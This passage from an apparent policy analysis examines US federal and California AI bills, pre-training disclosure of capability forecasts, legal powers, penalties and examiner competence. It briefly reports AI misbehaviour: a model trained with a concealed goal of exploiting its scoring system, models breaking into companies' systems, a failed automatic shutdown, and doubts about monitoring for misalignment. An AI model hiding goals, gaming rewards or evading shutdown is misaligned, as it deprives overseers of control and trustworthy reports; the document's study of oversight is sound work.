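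The Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. Suppose the Secretary served an order stopping a training run on 1 March:

- The company would have until 11 March to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
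- If it applied on that last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April.
- The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, 45 days after service, unless a final order replaced it.
- A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings.

If nothing changed, this run would stop for at least 19 weeks, about three times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one. A company could challenge a final order in federal court, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

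The Secretary would therefore have the power to stop a training run but no regular source of information about planned runs. The evidence would have to come from incident reports, quarterly summaries, auditors or whistleblowers, and most of it would concern models that already exist. This is a good argument for adding pre-training disclosure to the bill. A disclosure could show that a company expected its next model to exceed a danger threshold and had not tested the automatic shutdown, and officials could ask about that long before they needed an emergency order. It would rarely prove that a catastrophe was imminent, because capability forecasts are so uncertain.

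If Congress passed the bill, this procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit how far officials could turn the June order's voluntary review into a mandatory licence.

### What states could no longer require

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" makes it arguable whether the clause covers existing laws, but the bill would bar states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them.

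The transparency area includes disclosures to a state about a model's "characteristics, capabilities, training, or deployment" if they relate to catastrophic risk, which almost exactly describes disclosure before training. As drafted, the FRONTIER Act would prevent California from requiring a capability forecast and would not create a federal requirement for one.

According to Ripon Advance, Obernolte argues that the bill gives developers clear rules and protects the public without undermining innovation, and the sponsors' summary warns against a patchwork of state regulations. The concern about a patchwork has some merit, since making a developer file different forecasts in ten states would not improve safety. But it is a much stronger argument for a single federal filing than for no filing at all.

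The FRONTIER Act will also lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the act lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again, and could use the opportunity to add a line to the disclosure statement.

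### California's AB 1

AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The assessment would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would also have to address severe threats of this kind. Internal use would become a legal decision point, much earlier in a model's life than release but still after most or all of its training.

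Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues for AB 1 by noting that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold in current state law. The public therefore knows about them mostly because companies chose to disclose them. The bill would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

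Newsweek reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan says the orders could also require a company to disclose information relevant to a critical safety incident. After OpenAI's September incident, the office might have demanded the shutdown plan for the replacement run because the first shutdown had failed, but it would have no such reason to ask without an incident.

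Legislators could add disclosure before training by making the start of a large training run a third occasion for a risk assessment, which the company would have to send to the office before the run begins. Because a developer can only forecast a model's capabilities at that stage, the law would need to specify what evidence must support the forecast. Otherwise, a company could comply by submitting a paragraph of unsupported assurances.

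Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, strongly endorses AB 1, provided that legislators fix some technical problems. He also reports that the speaker of the state assembly is a co-author and that state Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. That backing makes AB 1 a more promising bill to amend than most of the federal proposals.

### California's SB 27

SB 27 is much more aggressive. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, state senator Josh Becker, as saying that AI is "just moving too fast". The bill would limit the share of computing power that very large developers can devote to frontier AI research, and make them wait before using new models in that research. Lifland and colleagues report that both restrictions would begin on 1 April 2027, but that the bill does not yet specify the percentage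 or the length of the delay.

Research here includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Suppose legislators capped it at half of a company's computing capacity, and a company could perform 10^26 operations a month on all its chips. It could use at most 5 × 10^25 operations a month for research. A pretraining run of 10^26 operations would take at least two months, even if the company stopped all other research, and four months if the run got half of the research allowance.

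The delay would start when the developer last changed the model's weights. Until it ended, the company could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. If the delay were 60 days and post-training ended on 31 August, the company could start using the model to automate that research on 30 October. But if it fine-tuned the model again on 15 October, it would have to wait until 14 December.

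Neither the fixed research allowance nor the delay requires a company to tell anyone what it expects from a new model, but both would give it strong reasons to plan carefully. A company with a fixed allowance has to budget for a large run well in advance, and one facing a delay has to decide when post-training will end. Much of the planning information in a disclosure file would therefore already exist.

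Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, risk reduction and serving customers. Lifland and colleagues say the reports would also cover the capabilities of frontier models and the results of employee surveys, including estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. A jump in research compute might show that a large training run had begun, but readers would learn this only after it started and would not know what the company was trying to build.

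Legislators could require each report to list the large training runs planned for the next six months, as the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have done. The capability forecasts and supporting tests would go in a confidential annex because the main report is public. With monthly reports, a company could hardly decide on a large run and start it between filings, as that rule's quarterly schedule would have allowed.

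The reports would be hard to trust at first because independent verification would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap, and the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues consider this too weak and too slow, but they support the bill. They think that, quite optimistically, it might give an extra year or so for safety research and stronger national or international rules.

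They also worry that it will come too late, because their median forecasts for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers all fall in 2027. California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, White reports, and a state law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. To meet the April date, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each house to pass the bill as an urgency measure.

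Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, but says he would not have done so a year ago because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI may soon be able to improve itself without much human help. He also notes that an OpenAI employee known as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about capping the share of compute that goes to research. Those doubts are reasonable, because a percentage cap lets a company do more research if it buys more chips, which could favour the richest developers and encourage them to build even more data centres.

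A common objection to such bills is that they favour the established labs. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier labs, which would be at a disadvantage. His reply works well for SB 27, which directly limits what the largest companies can do.

### Whether the California bills could survive a federal law

The FRONTIER Act's list of forbidden state rules does not include limits on research compute or delays in using a model. California could argue that both would survive, but the monthly reports would probably not survive if they count as catastrophic-risk transparency. AB 1 would be more vulnerable because much of it concerns risk assessments, outside evaluators and incident reports.

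The Great American AI Act would go further. For three years after enactment, its discussion draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek reports that this could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. That description is broad enough that the compute cap could be at risk. The draft has no legal force, and nobody has formally introduced it in Congress.

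### Other federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data, model weights and detailed information about training. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

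The bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could arguably request a company's plans before the run began. No other federal bill covered here gives officials such a direct way to ask. But officials would have to know about the run, and the ban on deployment would do little to deter a company that meant to keep the model for internal use. An automatic duty to file a set number of days before training would solve the first problem, and a separate penalty for late filing would solve the second. Critics can fairly object that a department holding several companies' model weights would attract thieves, though a disclosure filed before training would include no weights because they wouldn't exist yet. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

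Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 over which companies it would cover. Amodei's November principles are more relevant to the timing of disclosure because they tie a duty to the start of training. A bill based on them would need to make developers send the regulator a risk assessment before the training run, along with the forecast and tests it is based on. Congress could adopt that requirement without the power to block training, which is likely to be far more controversial.

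A bill announced on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go well beyond disclosure. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department could ask for evidence before training only if its rules added that step. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

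### The smallest useful amendments

The table gives each measure's latest status and the smallest edit that would add disclosure before training. For Anthropic's proposal, the third column describes Amodei's principles.

| Measure | Latest status | Main point of review or reporting | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Issued June 2026; framework finalised in August and still unpublished in mid-October | Voluntary access, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Invite a forecast of the classified test score before training |
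| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; lapses on 3 January unless passed | Summaries of risk from internal use; report at release | Add planned runs and capability forecasts to the disclosure statement |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Risk assessment before internal use and before release | Require an assessment before training, and send it to the state |
| California SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Monthly public reports | List planned runs, with forecasts in a confidential annex |
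| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025; lapses on 3 January unless passed | On request, and before deployment | Replace requests with an automatic filing before each large run |
| Anthropic's proposal | Draft bill, October 2026; further principles, November 2026 | Risk assessment at the start of training and of internal use | Send the assessment to the regulator a fixed time before the run |
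| Sanders–Casar bill | Announced September 2026 | Approval before deployment, after a pause in development | Require a filing before training once the pause ends |

The FRONTIER Act needs the fewest additions, since it already requires a filing, names an official to receive it and bans development without it. Its supporters may still resist adding a capability forecast, because they present the bill as clear rules for a handful of companies, and a forecast of what a model will be able to do is far harder to get right than a list of owners. A company might fear that officials would treat a wrong forecast as a false statement. The bill already protects statements in release reports if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Extending that protection to forecasts would make the amendment easier to accept and give companies less reason to make their forecasts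 too vague to be useful.

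## What powers can compel a developer to disclose, and what limits them?

Any of the amendments described above would give a regulator clearer authority to demand evidence before training. Without an amendment, American officials would have to use laws written for other purposes. The most promising is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that the Biden administration used in 2023, but Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. Even a dedicated statute would have to comply with the constitutional limits on compelled speech and searches, and its penalties would have to be severe enough to deter companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

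### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, for instance by moving military orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, grants a much milder power. It lets the president obtain information, reports and records from any person by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The section is not limited to finished products, so officials could ask about a training run that a company has only planned.

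The section also restricts the government. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish the company's answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI cited the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for its reporting duty. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the duty would apply to OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. No court ruled on whether this use of the Act was lawful before Trump revoked the order.

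Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that section 705 of the Defense Production Act did not authorise the order. She accepts that the section is broadly worded, but points out that the information must serve the Act's purposes, chiefly ensuring that the country has the goods and services its defence needs. AI was not in short supply, and in her view the order gathered information to prepare for future regulation and to address harms such as bias and job losses, which have little to do with defence. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political significance.

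Mehra's point about purpose is good, but she takes her examples of social harms from the order's general statements of policy. The reporting duty covered models that posed serious risks to security or public health, and the Commerce Department justified its proposed rule mainly on national defence grounds. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which can be digital. The objection based on the major questions doctrine seems weaker, because an agency claims far less power when it requires information from companies than when it tells them what to build.

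Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, also considers the 2023 reporting duty far more modest than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models. He thinks the duty makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all. However, the order that imposed the duty was revoked and no court reviewed it, so it is a fairly weak precedent.

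A narrow request would probably survive a challenge. Mehra herself expects courts to defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, if it showed a concrete link to defence, a specific threat and a tangible need. A request for a cyberattack forecast, so that agencies could help power companies prepare, nearly meets that test. The threat is also less speculative than when she wrote, because models have since broken into real companies' systems. The full specimen submission would be harder to justify under the Act.

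The more immediate problem is that the power may lapse. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's end date from 30 September to 11 December. The president signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Under Section 705, the power continues for two years after the Act ends, but according to a note in the Code, the section itself terminates under the Act's general expiry clause. An agency that relied on those two years would risk a lawsuit and would struggle to explain how its questions helped administer an Act that had mostly expired.

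Congress is considering a longer renewal of the DPA. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a House committee approved the DPA Modernization Act by 41 votes to none in April. Adding a sentence to that bill to authorise reports on planned large training runs would answer most of Mehra's objection.

### Other levers

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also finds promise in export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But it concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

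The FTC enforces competition and consumer-protection law, and it can order companies to file special reports. In January 2024 it used this power to question five companies about AI investments and partnerships. It could ask about a model before training, but only to serve competition or consumer protection, and a forecast of how much the model might help someone build a biological weapon does not fit either purpose well. The emergency powers require a threat from abroad, so they are poorly suited to an American company training a model in Texas. An analysis in Lawfare considered using them to require vetting of models and quickly dismissed the idea.

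**Government contracts.** An agency could refuse to buy models from any developer that doesn't file a disclosure before its large training runs. This requirement would bind only developers that want government contracts. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government can't use funding conditions to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. A clause covering only models offered to the government is therefore legally safer than one covering everything a company trains, but the company may not know before training which models it will offer.

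The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how contract pressure can escalate. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. The administration then did so and banned Anthropic's products across the government. An article in Lawfare argues that this went beyond what the statute allows. A published clause that applied equally to every bidder would be easier to defend than a threat against one company.

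**Chip exports.** The Commerce Department can attach conditions to licences for exporting advanced chips, including a duty to report large training runs on those chips before they start. But a developer that trains on chips in the United States usually needs no export licence, so these conditions would not cover most frontier training runs.

Cloud providers know when a customer reserves a very large computing cluster, often weeks before training begins. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to make providers identify their largest AI customers, as banks must identify theirs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required providers to report foreign customers training large models that could aid cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

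A provider can calculate the most compute a customer could use, though it can't forecast a model's capabilities. In the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 52 days, that maximum is 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what the developer would use. A regulator could compare providers' reports of these maximums with developers' submissions to find undeclared runs. It would still need another source of information for companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta.

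### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right of people and companies not to speak, as well as their right to speak. Courts give governments more leeway to require disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might owe court costs. A state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

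*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that leniency. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state services that included abortion. The Court ruled that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services and abortion is a controversial subject. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. The incidents of 2026 would help a government defending AI disclosure argue that the harm is more than hypothetical.

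The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the law compelled companies to give opinions on contested political questions. It therefore applied its strictest test and found that the law would probably fail it. A disclosure form for AI developers should therefore avoid asking whether a model will spread "misinformation" or is politically biased.

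The two notices in *NIFLA* and the reports in *X Corp.* were meant for the public. But customers never see a confidential submission, so the company doesn't appear to endorse a message chosen by the state. The government also could not collect taxes or supervise banks without compelling private reports. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington used similar reasoning to reject an investment manager's objection to filing its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was the only audience for the information at issue.

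A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law requiring online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The state argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the speech, and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. It cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision striking down California's confidential collection of charities' donor lists.

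The children's law case is the most troubling precedent for disclosure before training, because it also involved a private forecast of harm. But that law made companies judge which lawful content was harmful, and effectively pushed them to censor it. A forecast that a model will solve 55% of 500 hacking problems is about a product's technical performance, and a later test can check it. The donor-list case involved people's freedom to join groups anonymously, which a file about chips and test scores does not affect.

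There is still little case law on AI disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. xAI sued to block it, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. That preliminary ruling helps supporters of disclosure somewhat, since a requirement to disclose publicly is usually harder to defend than a requirement to disclose confidentially to a regulator. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and AB 2013 covers data a company has already used, while forecasting a model's capabilities involves more judgement.

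Requiring the dates, compute and past test results in the specimen submission should be lawful under any of these cases, but requiring the forecast is more open to challenge. Legislators could protect the forecast requirement by asking for the company's own estimate of its model's score on named tests and leaving the regulator to decide whether that score is dangerous. They should also show that officials will use each item, since California's failure to make much use of the donor lists it collected counted against the state.

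Requiring approval or banning release raises a different constitutional issue. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting the open release of models would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it occurs. A rule that only requires disclosure does not stop any speech, so it is considerably easier to defend.

### Searches and inspections

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses, but it gives agencies wide latitude to require written reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order requiring companies to file special reports. The Court held that an agency may demand such reports if it has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A fixed list of questions about training runs above a stated threshold should meet that test easily.

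An agency normally needs the company's consent or a warrant to enter nonpublic areas of a business. It can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a crime if it shows that it chose the site under a reasonable, neutral inspection plan.

The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), warrantless inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit their timing, place and scope. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had regulated them for centuries. Frontier AI would probably not qualify today because its regulation is so new.

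*Patel* also held that a business must normally be able to challenge a demand for records before a neutral decision-maker without being penalized for it. A regulator could satisfy this by giving a developer ten days to object to a subpoena for the logs of its small training runs. If the developer's filing were due 30 days before a run, that would still leave time for a quick ruling. An unannounced visit to a cluster would need a warrant, except perhaps in an emergency.

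### What refusing would cost

The sanctions in current laws and the main bills differ enormously.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine, unless stated | Could it halt training? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000 for a wilful failure, with up to a year in prison | No, but a court can order the company to answer |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not directly, but the Commission can keep a model off the EU market |
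| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| FRONTIER Act, missing or false disclosure statement | $10,000 a day (fixed) | Probably, through a court order |
| FRONTIER Act, other reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | A court can order compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | Yes |
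| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | No, but it bans deployment |

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and plans a 10^26 FLOP run costing $140 million. It expects the new model to add $3 billion in revenue in its first year, or about $8.2 million a day. The law requires a submission 30 days before the run, and the company has missed the deadline. It can file and wait 30 days, losing up to about $247 million in revenue, or start on 1 March without filing and finish pretraining on 10 June, after 102 days.

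| If the law used | Fine for not filing | Share of the run's cost | Share of the $247 million saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.007% | 0.004% |
| $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $10,000 a day | $1.02 million | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $1 million a day | $102 million | 73% | 41% |
| 3% of turnover | $300 million | 214% | 122% |

Only the fine based on turnover exceeds what the company would save by breaking the law, and that assumes the regulator is certain to catch it and impose the maximum. If the company expected a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about $493 million to remove the financial incentive. These figures overstate the temptation, because damage to reputation, legal costs and the risk of prison would deter many executives even with much smaller fines. A company that planned properly would also save nothing by breaking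 the law, because it would have filed on time.

A single fine gives a late company no reason to file, whereas a daily fine keeps growing until it does. A fine based on a percentage of turnover would be zero for a well-funded newcomer with no revenue, so the EU's €15 million alternative is useful. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, tied some fines to the cost of training compute, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. That would be up to $14 million or $42 million here, but those fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

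The table also shows a problem with adding capability forecasts to the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sets a specific fine of $10,000 a day for a missing statement, but it also sets a general fine of up to $1 million a day for any violation of the same section. A company would argue that the specific fine applies instead of the general one. Congress should clarify which fine applies if it puts anything important in the statement.

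### Orders to stop

An order to stop training costs a developer far more than most fines. The 19-week suspension in the earlier FRONTIER Act example would delay this company's model by the same period and cost it about $1.1 billion in revenue. Idle chips would cost it roughly another $1.4 million a day unless it found other work for them. A mistaken order would cost just as much, so any order to stop training needs strong evidence and a prompt hearing.

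An order not to start training is usually less damaging than an order to stop partway, because the company can use the chips for other work and has no half-trained weights to protect. It works particularly well when a company hasn't made a required submission, because the company can end the delay by filing.

The FRONTIER Act might already allow a court to order a company to stop training until it files a current statement. The bill would ban development without one, and the attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce that ban. The judge presumably wouldn't need to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The company might argue that the bill's emergency procedure is the only lawful way to stop training, but that procedure is exclusive only for actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress required the statement to include forecasts, the threat of such an order could become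 a stronger incentive to disclose them than the fine.

### Catching a false forecast

To tell whether a forecast is dishonest, a regulator needs to compare it with what the company believed at the time. Internal forecasts, results from small training runs, budget papers and presentations to investors would all help show that. If a company told investors that its next model would transform cybersecurity but told the regulator to expect a modest improvement, the regulator should ask why.

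Companies would therefore need to keep these records, including drafts and tests they decided not to submit. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. The same period would suit forecasts. For models that a company never releases, the five years would start when the company last used the model internally.

Later results also provide evidence of whether forecasts were honest. Suppose a developer submits ten forecasts with 80% ranges, and only four results fall inside them. If the ranges were honest and the forecasts independent, so few would fall inside about 0.6% of the time. Forecasts for one model are not independent, since a single surprise in training can push every score up, so the true probability is higher. The pattern wouldn't prove that the developer lied, but it would justify inspecting the developer's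 records, especially if the model always did better than forecast.

A senior executive should sign each submission, certifying that the forecast is the company's real best estimate, that the file includes every relevant test result, and that no one has withheld a materially different internal forecast. A signature makes it harder for the company to blame a junior employee. Congress would not need to create a new offence for outright lies, because federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, with up to five years in prison.

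Omissions are harder to detect from outside, so reports from employees are important. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, although it would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationally, but it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it.

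A disclosure law should protect employees who report in good faith that a forecast is false, even if they are mistaken. It could also pay them. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same rule would pay at least $30 million on a $300 million fine, enough to compensate someone who might never work in the industry again, but as little as $100,000 on a $1 million fine.

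The government could also require disclosure through its contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on the government's behalf when a company lies to get paid, and keep part of any award. If a contract required an honest disclosure before training, an employee could sue over a false one, though a court would have to find that the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay.

### When an honest forecast is wrong

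In the specimen submission, the company expects its model to solve 55% of the hacking problems after post-training, and is 80% confident that the result will fall between 25% and 80%. Suppose the finished model solves 84%. An honest company should expect about one result in five to fall outside such a range, so the miss alone deserves no penalty. The case would be different if an internal memo written before the filing had predicted 80%, or if the company had left out small runs that suggested a score that high.

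Punishing honest forecasting errors would push companies to give ranges too wide to be useful, or to predict danger every time to protect themselves, so the regulator would soon learn to ignore the forecasts.

American securities law deals with a similar problem. Since 1995 it has protected many company forecasts from private lawsuits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings or the plaintiff can't prove the company knew they were false. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. Both rules would work well for capability forecasts.

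The FRONTIER Act's good-faith exception covers only release reports. A company can be fined for false information in a disclosure statement even if it didn't know the information was false. That standard is reasonable for a list of owners, which a company can check. For forecasts, Congress should penalise dishonesty, omitted evidence and careless work, but not honest errors.

The protection should end if the company stops believing its forecast and fails to correct it. If a checkpoint halfway through pretraining already solved 70% of the problems, the company would have to tell the regulator within the day or two allowed for reporting surprising scores. If it missed that deadline, its honesty before the run would no longer protect it.

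## Who would be competent to examine the submissions?

Penalties for dishonest or careless forecasts are useful only if examiners can recognise such forecasts. In the few weeks between filing and training, they would have to check the developer's calculations, repeat its most important tests and question its staff. Few people can do all of this, and many of them work for the companies that would file. The main candidates are government experts, publicly funded research centres, licensed private auditors and evaluators placed inside the companies.

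### Four weeks with a file

If the company in the specimen submission had to file 30 days before starting its training run on 1 March, the examiners would receive the file on 30 January and have about 20 working days to review it.

The loss forecast is the quickest part to check. Examiners can set aside the largest of the 24 small runs in the file, fit the scaling law to the rest and see how well it predicts the results left out. This takes a day or two. They can also pick a small run and watch the company repeat it. At the prices used earlier, repeating a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000 and take about three days on 1,000 chips. Submitting only the flattering results would be risky because the company wouldn't know in advance which run the examiners would pick.

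The forecast of hacking ability needs more judgement, because curves of quite different shapes may fit the results of the same small training runs. Examiners should try several curves and write down their own forecast before training starts. Their superiors can then compare these forecasts with the results and, over time, identify examiners who always agree with the company and are always wrong.

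Examiners should also test the company's preceding model themselves. The company reports that this model solved 24% of 500 hacking problems after post-training. If examiners try a random 100 of those problems to save time, chance could move the score by about 8 percentage points either way, so they might not notice if the true figure were 30%. With all 500, the margin is at most about 4 points. Examiners should use their own tools and instructions as well as the company's, because a better set-up can nearly double a score. They should also read the test records for signs of cheating.

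Interviews can expose problems that don't show up in the file. Examiners could separately ask each engineer who ran the small experiments what score they expect, and compare the answers with the range in the file. They could also ask to watch a test of the automatic shutdown. A live test might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's shutdown before it failed in September, though a written description probably wouldn't have.

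The examiners record which claims they checked, which they doubt and what they want to see at the first checkpoint. They don't have to declare the run safe, because the rule only requires the developer to disclose. The team still needs people who have recently trained large models, specialists in cyberattack, biology, statistics and computer security, and an investigator who knows how to get internal records out of a reluctant company.

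### How much the examiners need to see

Outsiders can find some problems from a system's outputs alone. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A capability that a model rarely displays, or a flaw in how a company measured it, is much harder to find through ordinary use.

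*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to a model's outputs, access to its internal workings, and access to surrounding information such as code, training data and internal test results. With a model's weights, auditors can fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities or trace how it reached an answer. Before training, the new model has no weights to examine, so the surrounding information is nearly all the evidence available. If a company refused to hand it over, the examiners would have little to study except the preceding model.

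An experiment at Anthropic suggests that access affects whether examiners can find problems in a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it questions failed. This is only suggestive evidence because just one team had restricted access, and researchers have improved their auditing tools since.

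The evaluation group METR had access to more information than the public when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

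METR's review is probably the best recent example of what competent outsiders can add, and it supports disclosure before training. If a company's current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance doesn't extend to a much more capable successor. An examiner who had the review and a forecast of a large jump in ability would have good reason to ask what had changed in the safeguards. However, the review covered existing models, and METR has not shown that outsiders can judge a forecast for an untrained one.

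A review also deserves less confidence if the company could have misled the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. A four-week review would belong near the bottom of that scale. The examiners should say so in their findings, or readers may mistake a quick check of documents for a thorough investigation.

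### Government experts

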